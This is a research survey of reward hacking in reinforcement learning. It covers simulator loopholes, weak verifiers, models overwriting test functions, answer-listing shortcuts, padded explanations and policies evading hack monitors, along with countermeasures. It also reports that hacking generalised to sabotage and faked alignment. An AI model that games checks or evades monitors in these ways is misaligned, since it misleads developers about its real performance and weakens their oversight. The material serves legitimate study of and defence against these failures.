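| Continuity counted only the windows played | Quitting after 5 of 60 windows, for full continuity | Divide by all the windows in the task |
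| Ending the episode cancelled open orders without fines | Leaving orders unshipped; 478 trials escaped at least five obligations each | Enforce everything due before the end |
| Relisting a withdrawn product cost nothing | Avoiding the listing fee; 201 free listings in 38 trials | Charge the fee whichever tool the model uses |
| Demand depended on the median price of all sizes, in stock or not | Listing a cheap size that did not exist and selling the others dear | Count only sizes in stock |
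| Any refund above a minimum earned full credit | Refunding 80 cents on the dollar | Scale the credit with the share refunded |

The counts measure how often a loophole earned reward, not how often a model tried to exploit it. Under the old rule, 97% of trials earned full continuity, but only 16 did so by walking off early.

The audit also found two bugs that penalised honest behaviour. In one, a customer who received a full refund in instalments still counted as unpaid, which affected 4,965 returns. In the other, rounding made some full refunds a fraction of a cent too large, so the payment system rejected them but accepted smaller ones. Training on that version would have given a policy an incentive to underpay customers.

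For each exploit, the researchers changed the simulator, wrote a test that fails if the fault returns, and added the exploit to a scripted "exploiter" that tries all of them. They rerun the exploiter whenever they recalibrate the scores, and reject a task's settings if the exploiter beats an honest strategy. After the fixes, the exploiter averaged 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the script that attends and does nothing, and 0.46, 0.64 and 0.76 for three honest scripts.

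The exploiter's low score shows that the known loopholes are closed, but not whether there are others. Two other tests give better evidence about that. In one, the best scores on a single task were 0.21 from 300 episodes of random search and 0.40 from 300 of hill-climbing, well below the pass mark of 0.72. In the other, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, with GRPO for 1,080 episodes. On held-out tasks, its average score rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of profitable episodes rose from 3% to 72%. Most of the improvement came from shipping on time and dealing with returns, as the designers would have wanted. But the run had only 36 training steps, and the trained model still did worse than a script that ships everything and makes no other decisions.

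The run had two other problems. At first the policy learned nothing, because nearly all its shops lost money and the business term scored every loss as 0. The researchers lowered the cut-off to −2 during training so that small losses would score higher than large ones. Later, the policy wrote emphatic, sometimes garbled messages in 19% of turns, up from under 1% before training. The reward depends on the state of the shop, so it doesn't penalize bad prose.

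AfterQuery, the company behind StoreBench, keeps the simulation engine private to protect the test, so outsiders can recompute a score from a published ledger but can't inspect the engine.

### Bugs in the simulated world

A policy can earn a high reward in simulation and still be useless outside the simulator, either because the code doesn't do what its programmers intended or because it correctly implements a wrong model of the world.

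Researchers who evolve virtual creatures have seen their algorithms exploit flaws in simulators since the 1990s. These algorithms copy and mutate the highest-scoring designs instead of updating a policy's weights, but they find loopholes in much the same way. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many examples. Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that calculated motion in small steps. Fast movements made the calculation inaccurate, and some creatures twitched small body parts to gain energy from the errors and shoot through the water. A later simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that their undersides sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and the pushes moved them along.

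Another project evolved a control program to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once because they produced forces too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. In the Atari game Q\*bert, an evolved player found a sequence of moves after which the game stopped advancing and kept adding points. This raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had never heard of the bug.

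Such bugs can stay hidden for decades, but they are usually easy to recognise once someone watches the behaviour. Programmers can then find and correct the faulty code. For the drifting creatures, the researchers raised the minimum body size and changed the time-step calculation, among other things.

### A faithful run of the wrong model

The second problem is a mismatch between the simulator and reality, which is harder to find by reading code because the code is correct. The simulator behind *PGDG* (2026) treats a cardboard box as rigid. Real cardboard gives a little at the edges, which changes the friction, and slipping was the most common failure when the trained policy handled real boxes. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the difference between simulation and reality as many smaller gaps like this one, and notes that policies can do very well in simulation by exploiting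 them.

Hickok measured the overall gap by running five policies, one of them a language-model agent, both in the simulator and on the physical arm. The simulator overestimated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but the five ranked in the same order in both. There are 120 ways to rank five policies, so the match is unlikely to be luck.

Simulators can also underestimate success. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a policy that stacked dishes in 100% of real trials and 34% of simulated ones. For three policies on two tasks, the simulator underestimated success by 32 to 66 percentage points. One of these policies succeeded in 40% of its real stacking attempts and in none of the simulated ones, so a pass-or-fail reward from that simulator would have given it nothing to learn from. A likely reason the errors differ in direction is that Hickok's policies had trained in simulation,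 whereas most studies of this kind take policies trained on real data and run them in a simulator.

For reinforcement learning, the ranking matters more than the level. Hickok's result is encouraging in that respect, but it has two limits. First, a good ranking in one setting may not carry over to another. Hickok cites a study with 1,115 real trials in which the ranking from SIMPLER, an established simulator, agreed only weakly with the real one. Second, Hickok's learned policies were trained to copy human demonstrations, not to raise the simulator's score. A policy trained to raise that score is more likely to depend on the simulator's errors.

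*Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes policies doing just that. The robot was told to lift a can and place it beside a pot, but the reward checked only whether the can ended up beside the pot. Some policies knocked the pot towards the can instead. Over five training runs with ordinary GRPO, the rate of such shoves ranged from 0.7% to 7%, and with a variant called RL-ZVP it reached 20%. The formula g allowed this because it ignored the lift, and the physics in f made it easier because a hard blow moved the simulated pot unrealistically far. On a real robot the pot moved much less, so shoves that had succeeded in simulation often failed.

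Deng and colleagues reduced the shoving by adding a small bonus for gentleness:

R = success + 0.2q

where q runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the robot presses harder on objects it should leave alone. Any success still beats any failure. The rate of shoves stayed between 0.6% and 1.3% in all five runs. In 25 trials on the real robot, this policy never shoved the pot, compared with once for GRPO and five times for RL-ZVP. It placed the can properly 6 times, against 4 and 2, which is too small a difference to prove much. The bonus cost almost nothing to compute, since a physics simulator already calculates the contact forces.

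Training on real hardware avoids the simulator's errors but can produce a similar problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a physical chip. The circuit worked perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip.

### Cheap formulas in place of slow tests

Sometimes a good simulation exists but runs too slowly to use as a reward. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a policy to arrange a chip's components, aiming for a chip that is fast, small and uses little power. Measuring those qualities requires running the rest of the design process, so this line of work rewards a low proxy cost, calculated from wire length, density and congestion.

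*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) compares this proxy with the final measurements for 30 layouts of one processor. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.40 for final wire length and 0.32 for power, but only 0.09 and 0.05 for two measures of timing. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.40 means that the proxy puts 70% of pairs in the right order, and 0.05 means about 53%, barely better than chance. In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran the results of six algorithms through the full design process and also found that intermediate scores predicted the final results poorly.

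*That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), written by the method's developers in response to an earlier study with similar figures, argues that the correlations are mostly positive and that proxies in machine learning are often only weakly correlated with their targets. This argument has some merit, because the 30 layouts all had a low proxy cost, and a correlation within such a narrow range is usually weaker than one across good and bad layouts together. The proxy may still be able to tell a terrible layout from a decent one. But a policy also produces low-cost layouts after long training, so the proxy may give the least guidance when the policy is relying on small differences in it.

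A policy could find a similar shortcut in drug discovery, where a docking program fits a molecule into a pocket on a protein and calculates how well it should bind. In *Molecular Dynamics-Guided Triage of Approved Drugs Against Escherichia coli Resistance Targets*, the docking score favoured large molecules for every protein tested, with a rank correlation as strong as 0.78 between score and size. The same few big drugs ranked near the top for unrelated proteins, while drugs known to work ranked in the middle. A policy trained to raise this score would probably start by proposing bigger molecules.

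Laboratory tests show how often high-scoring molecules are active. *Ultrahigh-Throughput Virtual Screening Strategies against PPI Targets* reports that typically 1% to 40% of selected molecules prove active. In *Accurate prediction of protein–ligand interactions*, 23 of 63 (36.5%) were active. Its scoring method combined a physical formula with neural networks and separated active from inactive molecules better than two conventional docking programs did, so a formula that people can read is not always more accurate.

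More searching doesn't always make results worse. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a search of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger search is like best-of-n sampling with a much larger n, and it found molecules that had better scores and bound more strongly in the laboratory. The comparison is weak because the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search, but it gives no sign that the larger search was too large.

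### When the simulator is a neural network

Writing physics code for every object a robot might encounter is slow. Some developers instead train a world model, a network that predicts a video of what will happen if the robot carries out a planned series of actions. A learned reward model then scores the video. Nobody can read the rule the world model uses to predict, for example, whether a cup slips.

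In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how far such scores can be trusted. For each of 384 starting situations, they took five short candidate action sequences, including the existing training example. The reward model scored an imagined video of each candidate. They then compared its choices with the results of running the same actions in LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, where a hand-written formula rated the outcomes.

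In 310 situations, a candidate other than the existing example had the highest predicted score. The new candidate turned out worse in 219 of them. Average quality still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, so the 91 improvements must have been larger on average than the losses. With imagined videos, the reward model picked the best of the five candidates 33% of the time. A version that saw only the first image, the instruction and the planned actions did so 30% of the time, so the imagined videos added little. A version that saw recordings of the actual outcomes still picked the best candidate only 51% of the time.

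Kong and colleagues then trained another network, an auditor, to recognise candidates that the reward model was likely to overrate. They accepted a new candidate only if its predicted advantage was large enough and the auditor's risk estimate was low. This cut the share of harmful replacements from 71% to 53%. Policies trained to imitate the chosen examples succeeded in 76.3% of tests, compared with 74.2% when the reward model chose alone and 73.3% with the original examples.

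The auditor helped, but its training labels came from running actions in the conventional simulator. A world model is most useful where no such simulator exists, and there the developers would need to get those labels from real robot trials. Choosing among five candidates is also very mild optimisation. Other groups train policies by reinforcement learning inside imagined videos, which gives the policy far more chances to find futures the world model gets wrong. Hickok cites a finding that released world models often predict success for attempts known to have failed.

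### What a simulator costs

A simulator takes more work to build than an answer matcher, which takes an afternoon to write. For the robot arm, Hickok scanned a room and prepared 138 virtual objects, about 60 of them copies of real objects whose appearance and physical behaviour had to match the originals. A person operating the arm by remote control confirmed that it could grasp every one. This care seems to matter, because in another study that Hickok cites, simulated and real results correlated at 0.90 with carefully built scenes and 0.51 with a default reconstruction.

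Building StoreBench required 40 suppliers, about 5,200 products and 18 months of invented trading history, which 31 automatic checks test for consistency. Running it is expensive too. A 30- to 45-day episode costs about $1 to $31 in fees for the models with published prices, and a full year costs $185 on average. Reinforcement learning needs many episodes, although developers who train their own model pay for computing time instead of fees.

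Even then, the shop has no advertising, its competitors follow scripts, and its customers respond to prices according to a formula. Raghuvanshi and colleagues did not compare it with a real business, so nobody knows how closely it matches one. Simulators are most trustworthy where people already understand the rules, as in games and much of mechanics, or where they can keep checking the simulator against the world. The result of an essay, a lesson or advice to a worried patient depends on how a particular person reacts, and no one has rules good enough to simulate that reaction.

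## How do models exploit rewards computed by programs?

A policy can get an undeserved reward from a program in two ways. It can tamper with the checker so that the check no longer runs as written, or it can write an output that passes the unmodified check without doing the task.

A policy can tamper with its reward only if it has access to the program that computes it. When a program tests a policy's code, the tests and the code often run in the same process or share files, so the code may be able to replace a test function, delete assertions, or end the program before a test fails. The reward then loses the main advantage of being inspectable, because the score no longer comes from the rule that the developers read. Developers can prevent this with ordinary software security, such as keeping the tests where the submitted code can't change them.

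A model can exploit a checker without tampering with it, by producing outputs that pass because of what the checker leaves out. These outputs may handle only the cases it tests, have the right form but no content, or include so much that some of it is bound to count. Most of the bugs in Ray's fuzzing study allowed exploits of this kind. Locking files doesn't prevent them, so developers have to change what the checker measures.

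Neither problem is rare. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 13 leading models on tasks graded by scripts, in which exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3% across models. In another audit, an attacker with multiple attempts per task found a wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software bugs to fix.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

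Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if every train gets the right direction. It does not compare the rule with a reference, because a rule can be written in many equivalent ways.

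A list of the eastbound trains also passes this check. Some models wrote only that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. Others wrote a list that looks like a rule, in which a train goes east if it has one of several individually named cars.

To detect such lists, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars without changing their colours or other attributes, then tested the same output again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. The test needs only the model's output, so outsiders can run it on models whose weights are secret.

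The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, used a shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while the full GPT-5 used one on four puzzles in total. GPT-5 mini used none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Models that the researchers believed had no RLVR training, including GPT-4o, used none.

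Helff and colleagues' comparison only weakly supports their conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and GPT-5 nano alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts. Two OLMo models, whose developers have documented their RLVR training, used no shortcuts, while a third with longer RLVR training used 13.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and one with a checker that renames the trains and cars. With the ordinary checker, scores before and after renaming rose together until about step 250. Then the reward kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

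Renaming closes this loophole but not every related one. A "rule" could simply describe each eastbound train in full, with "or" between the descriptions. It would still pass after the renaming because the attributes keep their names, but it would explain nothing. To reject it, the checker would also have to limit the rule's length or test it on new trains.

### Obeying the format and neglecting the question

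Instruction following is a more everyday example. IFBench, a common benchmark, takes ordinary requests and adds requirements that a program can check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examines how such requirements affect the rest of the answer. The researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation, and model judges gave its response 9.33 out of 10. When the researchers added the requirement to include exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker gave this reply full credit, but the judges gave it 2.00.

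Training on such checks makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues used GRPO to train models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations. On average, the share of prompts whose requirements the models met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the quality, so the scores have the usual weaknesses of model judges, but they fell in all five configurations.

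Bayes' rule shows what the reward omits. For a request x, requirements c and response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every response. The checker covers the first term on the right, which concerns whether the response meets the requirements. The reward omits the second term, which concerns how plausible the response is as an answer to the request alone.

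The researchers estimated the missing term as the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives the response when it sees only the request. When they rewarded this number directly, the model produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Their method, CALIF, therefore sets limits on it. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the requirements and once without, and the log-probabilities of these answers become the lower and upper bounds, respectively. A response between the bounds gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one requirement. A response below the lower bound gets the ordinary reward, and one above the upper bound gets no reward.

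With CALIF, the models met the requirements on 34.6% of prompts, and quality averaged 4.59, slightly above its starting level. Protecting quality removed more than half of the gain in meeting requirements. It also made the reward harder to inspect, since part of it comes from a network's probabilities.

### Weakening a verifier on purpose

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking in a task small enough to compute the true reward exactly. Most studies instead rely on a judge, a stricter test suite or another imperfect measure for the true reward. The task uses gates, which are short lists of rules that allow or block an action by an AI agent. A gate's decision depends on ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. The features have few possible values, so there are only 124,416 possible contexts, and a program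 can compute the gate's decision in every one. The policy has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it.

A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision regardless of the other features. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. For example, suppose a gate blocks every external message that contains a password. That a message is external and contains a password is then a minimal sufficient reason for blocking it. If the sender's role is added, the set is still sufficient but no longer minimal.

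The true reward is based on two quantities. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall R is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, taking the best-covered reason if there are several. They combine as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features form the only minimal reason and an explanation cites eight features, including those three. Then P = 3/8 and R = 1, so F1 is about 0.55.

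The researchers weakened the exact verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every output, but its scores didn't affect training. Before training, the model averaged 0.731 on 96 held-out episodes, each asking for one explanation. The table gives the true score after training, with two values where they ran two seeds. Selection error is the probability that the verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, counting ties as half.

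| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.000 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Only the correct decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency of the cited features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Exact reward, with 5% of features misread at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| The same, with 15% misread | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
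| The same, with 30% misread | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Exact reward, with similar features treated as one | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Exact reward for an outdated gate that lacks one rule | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Exact reward, with a model judge reading the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

In the first run with the sufficiency reward, the proxy ended at 0.940 on the held-out episodes while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. Adding a feature can never make a set less sufficient, so an explanation that cites every feature gets the maximum reward. The recall reward has the same weakness, and the policy exploited it the same way.

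The reward for correct decisions failed differently. Nearly every output stated the right decision, so all the outputs in a group usually earned the same reward, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

### Predicting the failure before training

Arunkumar and colleagues audited each verifier without a policy. For 60 contexts, they generated explanations of known quality, some faithful, some padded and some wrong. They recorded the selection error and whether the verifier scored explanations too high on average (an optimistic verifier) or too low (a pessimistic one). They then used a short pilot run to measure how often the rewards within a group differed.

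These measurements indicate which problems to expect in training. An optimistic verifier that often misranks explanations is prone to hacking, because some bad behaviour that the policy can produce scores well. A pessimistic verifier that misranks just as often mostly wastes the training signal, as the runs with randomly misread features show. A verifier with a low selection error does little harm even if its scores are all too high or too low, since GRPO compares outputs only within a group. The audit found that the model judge made few ranking errors, and training against it did no measurable harm. The researchers had informally expected the policy to hack this judge, whose scores looked too generous at the start of training.

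In the original runs, the loss of true reward compared with exact-reward training roughly followed

loss ≈ β · s · u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps in which rewards within a group differed. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. An optimistic verifier with s = 0.2 and u = 0.5 would therefore cost about 0.18.

The researchers fitted this formula after the runs had finished, so the replication, which used different software and a second model, is the real test. The sufficiency reward did damage in all ten new runs, and optimistic verifiers again did more harm for a given selection error. But the damage from the sufficiency reward was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. Developers can therefore use the audit to identify which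 verifiers to distrust, but not to predict how much damage to expect. They also need examples with a known true ranking, which are easy to generate for lists of features but much harder for essays.

### Does training tolerate a checker's errors or amplify them?

Some studies report that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while others report that small errors ruin a training run. Distinguishing random errors from systematic ones resolves much of this disagreement.

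Suppose a checker accepts wrong outputs at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at a rate ρ⁻, with nothing but chance deciding which. A right output then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one ρ⁺, so the difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Without errors, the difference would be 1. With error rates of 10% and 20%, it is 0.7, so the learning signal is weaker but still points in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. But tolerance varies between models, and a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped.

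A checker makes systematic errors when the output has a particular property, and the policy can learn to produce that property. In experiments summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and co-workers planted such errors in arithmetic checkers. When any answer containing the word "python" passed, accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When answers beginning with "Certainly" passed, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the policy never learned to exploit it. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger brought and how often the policy already produced it.

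Errors in real test suites are systematic too, since a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how these errors affect training, and chose the main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, with five runs in each of two conditions. One condition used MBPP's own tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred newer tests per task. Everything else was the same.

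The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but hardly affected what the policy learned. After 400 steps, the policy trained on the stricter tests was only 0.20 points better on held-out tasks, and the data ruled out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. About 48% were definitely wrong, but the stricter tests may have wrongly rejected the rest.

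False positives were as common at the start of training as later on, and the untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. The policy apparently kept making its old mistakes and being rewarded for them. Zhang also predicted which tasks would reward false positives by taking 16 of the untrained model's programs for each task and counting how many passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the reward later given for false positives. Zhang trained only small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and only briefly, so other models could behave differently.

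Countdown-Code, an experiment by Khalifa and co-workers that Gupta and Joshi cite, let the policy overwrite the tests and had a very different result. The researchers first trained six models to imitate worked examples, 1.2% of which contained a hack. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the contaminated examples, two of eight models still learned to hack. Hacking peaked at 80% to 90% of outputs.

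### Errors that many tasks share

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) suggests what may separate these cases. The identity behind DPO implies that when a policy maximises a reward minus a KL penalty, two outputs with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other as in the starting policy. If the starting policy writes three right answers for every wrong one that the program accepts, so does the optimal policy. By this account, training preserves the starting policy's accepted errors but does not make them more common relative to right answers.

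Real training takes small steps on one network that handles every prompt, so learning on one problem affects the others. Suppose a particular wrong answer passes on a fraction u of the problems, and the policy currently passes on a fraction V of its attempts. Where the checker accepts the wrong answer, its reward is 1 − V above average. Elsewhere its reward is V below average. If the policy is equally likely to give that answer to every problem, the net push is

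u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

When the pass rate is 60%, training suppresses a wrong answer that passes on 10% of problems and reinforces one that passes on all of them. As the pass rate rises, training can begin to suppress an error it once reinforced. The formula leaves out the effect of a problem's own updates, which can be just as large.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny network with about 100,000 parameters, which learned 64 multiplication problems. The checker always accepted one wrong answer per problem, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same one. Wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted outputs at the start. After training, they made up 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 shared one. The 16.0% is an average of runs that varied widely, and the increase from 12.8% was well within the margin of error. At a higher learning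 rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points when all the problems had the same wrong answer. The effect of sharing disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network.

The researchers compared two fixes that removed equally many errors from the checker, so counting its errors would not have distinguished them. Removing the shared error led to higher accuracy than removing the scattered ones, by 8 points at the standard learning rate and 38 points at a higher one.

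The false positives in Zhang's experiment were specific to single tasks, while overwriting the tests in Countdown-Code worked on every task. This difference fits the theory, but Li and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and have not measured the relevant quantities in either study. A one-token trigger such as "python" is also easy to share across tasks, which would help explain the collapse that Egashira and co-workers observed.

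### When hacking spreads beyond the task

A policy that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about possible hacks and trained it on coding environments from the company's production runs. The model learned to hack, and in situations unrelated to the rewarded tasks it also attempted sabotage and pretended to agree with its developers' aims. Because the researchers supplied the information about hacks, the experiment shows that hacking can lead to wider misbehavior but doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

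Less obvious errors may not cause misbehaviour to spread. Zhang points out that a wrong program that passes a weak test usually looks like an honest attempt, whereas a program that overwrites the test looks like cheating. Zhang's experiment did not test whether this difference determines if misbehaviour spreads.

Cheating also distorts measurements of what models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating. The evaluation did not train the model, so it provides no evidence about which rewards led to the cheating. But a developer who relied on such a score to decide when to stop training could be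 badly misled.

### Why training records are not enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the data a training run already produces are not enough on their own to detect hacking. The checker can return the same rewards in a run where every output it accepts is correct and in a run where some are wrong. The policy then receives the same updates in both, and the logs differ only by chance. Any alarm based only on the logs must therefore be equally likely to go off in either run. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the logs is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

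The proof assumes that nobody uses outside knowledge of what is correct. A person uses such knowledge when they read a log and notice that the model listed trains instead of giving a rule. A developer also uses it when they run a stricter checker on saved outputs. Logs are still useful, but only alongside another way to tell what is correct.

The researchers' own method gets this information from audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted outputs are really correct. Let g be the direction in which ordinary training changes the policy's weights, and h the direction that most increases the probability of the errors found by the audits. Moving directly against h could also make correct answers rarer, because one set of weights produces both. The method therefore removes the part of h that lies along g and adds the correction

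−λ [h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g]

where λ sets its strength. The correction is at right angles to g, so it does not change how fast the acceptance rate rises, at least for small steps. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, every accepted output is either correct or an accepted error, so any probability the correction takes from the errors goes to correct answers.

The researchers tried this on a model with half a billion parameters that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. The model's initial training included examples of copying the hint. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted output, and 95.2% when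 they audited a quarter.

The task was built to make hacking easy, and the audits were always right. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs would also take a lot of work in a large run. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, for example, would have needed more than 600,000 audits if half of its 5.3 million outputs had passed.

### Comparing the interventions

*Steering RL Training* compares several interventions on one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three runs for each. The model solved programming problems and could overwrite the function that tested its code. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. Without an intervention, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after roughly 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained model hacked on 79% of test problems.

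Most of the interventions used a monitor to flag suspected hacks. A penalty lowers the reward for flagged outputs, while screening leaves them out of the update. With a perfect monitor, hacking fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Both groups of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, though it is unclear why. Screening was probably less effective because it doesn't train the policy against hacking. Outputs that overwrote the test but also solved the problem still earned full reward, and they became more common.

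Imperfect monitors also helped, but less reliably. A model judge was right only about half the time during training, although it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. Two of the three runs that used it for screening still ended in hacking. Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Penalties also fell on outputs that weren't hacks, and at the same monitor accuracy, models trained with penalties solved about 2.3 percentage points fewer problems than those trained with screening.

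A penalty for hacking has to be large enough to offset the reward from hacks that the monitor misses. Suppose a correct answer or a hack earns 1, the monitor catches 90% of hacks, and a penalty of 1 is subtracted from the reward for each hack it catches. A hack then earns 0.1 on average. If the policy solves only 5% of the problems without hacking, its honest attempts average 0.05, so training still favours hacking. A penalty of 2 would lower the average for a hack to −0.8.

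The policy may also learn to evade the monitor. In runs that ended in hacking, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end. In one run, the responses grew unusually long, and the judge was worse at assessing long responses. There were too few runs to establish that evasion caused the decline.

In inoculation prompting, developers use the training prompt to invite the policy to exploit loopholes, then later remove the invitation, hoping that the behaviour will disappear with it. In these runs it offered only partial protection, and the results varied widely. *Steering RL Training* reports that researchers at Anthropic had more success using it for a different goal, which was to stop hacking from spreading into other misbehaviour.

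When developers know where the fault in a checker is, they can repair it instead of using a monitor. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites in Zhang's study removed about half of the reward given for false positives. In another study, stricter graders cut exploits by AI agents from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success. Monitors and audits are more useful against loopholes that nobody has found yet.

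### Are proof checkers an exception?

Formal proof is the strongest candidate for a reward that a policy can't exploit. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every logical step of a proof. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey's claim that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate reward hacking, partly because a policy can't trick a proof checker.

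This is nearly true of the kernel, but the kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it receives. A person or a model has to translate the original problem into that statement, and may do so incorrectly. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement that some natural number n below 5 satisfies n − 5 = 0 is false in ordinary arithmetic but easy to prove in Lean, and a policy that submits a valid proof of it earns the reward.

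Such mistakes are common. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 flaws, including trivially true statements, statements that nobody could prove, and loopholes in the surrounding software. The audit confirmed 398 of these by mechanical proof, so the total is less certain.

The risk is greater when a model also translates the problem into a formal statement, which is necessary for using a proof checker on ordinary maths questions. In one such system, 15.5% of the answers that passed were wrong. Even so, policies trained with its verdicts averaged 35.40% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% for policies trained with known correct answers. The system checked only the policy's most frequent answer, so the policy had less opportunity to exploit a bad translation than if it had written the formal statement itself.

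## What do rules miss in tasks that have a right answer?

Exploits succeed when a rule accepts something it should reject. Rules also reject right answers, even in mathematics, where the developers already know the answer to every problem.

Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, 60 of them right, and a checker accepts 49, of which 48 are right. Its precision is 48/49, or 98%, and its recall is 48/60, or 80%. The other 12 right answers are false negatives and earn no reward.

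### Right answers in an unexpected form

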